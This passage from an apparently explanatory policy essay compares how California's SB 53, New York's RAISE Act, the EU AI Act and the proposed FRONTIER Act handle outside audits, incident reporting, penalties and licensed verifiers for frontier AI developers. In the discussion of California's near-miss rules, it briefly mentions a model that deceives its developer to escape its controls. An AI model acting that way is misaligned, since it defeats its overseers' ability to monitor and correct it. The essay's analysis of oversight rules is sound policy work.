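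The scores mean little without knowing how hard the testers tried. A company could report how often the same tests found a dangerous ability that someone had planted in a similar model. It would also have to describe the strongest model its own staff use, which may be months ahead of the one on sale, and give its forecast for its next model. Such forecasts are hard to get. Anthropic, for example, redacted its own from METR's November assessment.

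Some test results would help attackers or competitors if published, so an official may have to read them on the public's behalf. A company that has to publish every dangerous ability it finds also has a reason to run fewer tests, unless someone else decides which tests it must run.

### What the law required in late 2026

California, New York and Illinois have each passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three states' laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and most large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet those duties.

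The FRONTIER Act, a bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July, would go further than the state laws. The table uses the text in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors.

| | Must outsiders check the developer? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
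| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | 72 hours | Per violation for each day it continues: $1 million for breaking the reporting and outside-checking rules, $10 million for defying an emergency order to restrict a model |

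SB 53 mainly changes the incentive to be honest. A developer can still write its own safety framework, but can face a penalty for breaking it or for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger. It requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report, but it offers no reward for reporting.

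California's law requires less reporting of near misses. Model theft and loss of control generally count as incidents only if they cause death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can count without either. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law might not require anyone to report a similar event. The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement for theft and loss of control, according to its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

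The penalties differ even more. In the example above, a company would report an embarrassing incident only if it feared a penalty of more than $50 million. A single $1 million fine in California would not be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report could exceed $50 million after 51 days of concealment. But the bill would not make reporting any safer, because it contains no equivalent of the FAA's leniency towards pilots who report themselves.

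Europe's maximum fine is the only one that rises with the developer's revenue. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The Code also asks developers to have independent evaluators test their models, but developers can choose the evaluators. They can also skip this testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and find no qualified evaluator.

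### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of any developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. The developer could not make the auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. But the developer would choose the auditor and could switch to a different one the following year.

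Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier, a private organisation with a government licence. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not veto or soften the report first.

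The bill rewards verifiers for finding and reporting danger by letting them keep their licences. If a model turns out to be inadequately protected, its verifier loses its licence unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This could encourage verifiers to list every conceivable fault, but listing a fault protects them only if they also recommended an adequate remedy.

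Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity may be necessary to get anyone to do the work, since no verifier could pay for a catastrophe, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence.

Whether that is enough depends on how often someone checks. Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $50 million in future profits and carelessness would save it $200,000 a year. If the government noticed carelessness only after a disaster, and carelessness raised the chance of one by 0.1% a year, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year, less than the saving. If the government instead repeated one assessment in ten each year and caught half of the careless work among them, the expected loss would be 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million, far more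 than the saving. The bill allows the government to order such repeats at any time but does not require any.

Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, praised the bill's auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the bill's co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so some of these terms may change.

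### Federal law in place of state law

Without a new law, federal reviews depend on developers' cooperation, and a developer that expects a bad result can decline. President Trump's June order made cyber reviews of advanced AI voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

Congress could also weaken oversight by overriding state laws without replacing what they do. The June House draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Act's sponsors name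 the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

Developers would exchange weaker duties on audits and incident reports for stronger ones. But states could no longer experiment with assigning auditors at random or testing them with planted flaws, even if the federal government did neither. It is less clear whether California's protection for whistleblowers would survive. The sponsors' summary does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects closed to the states. Under the summary, laws that apply generally would remain in force, but SB 53's protection may not qualify because it was written specifically for people who work on advanced AI.
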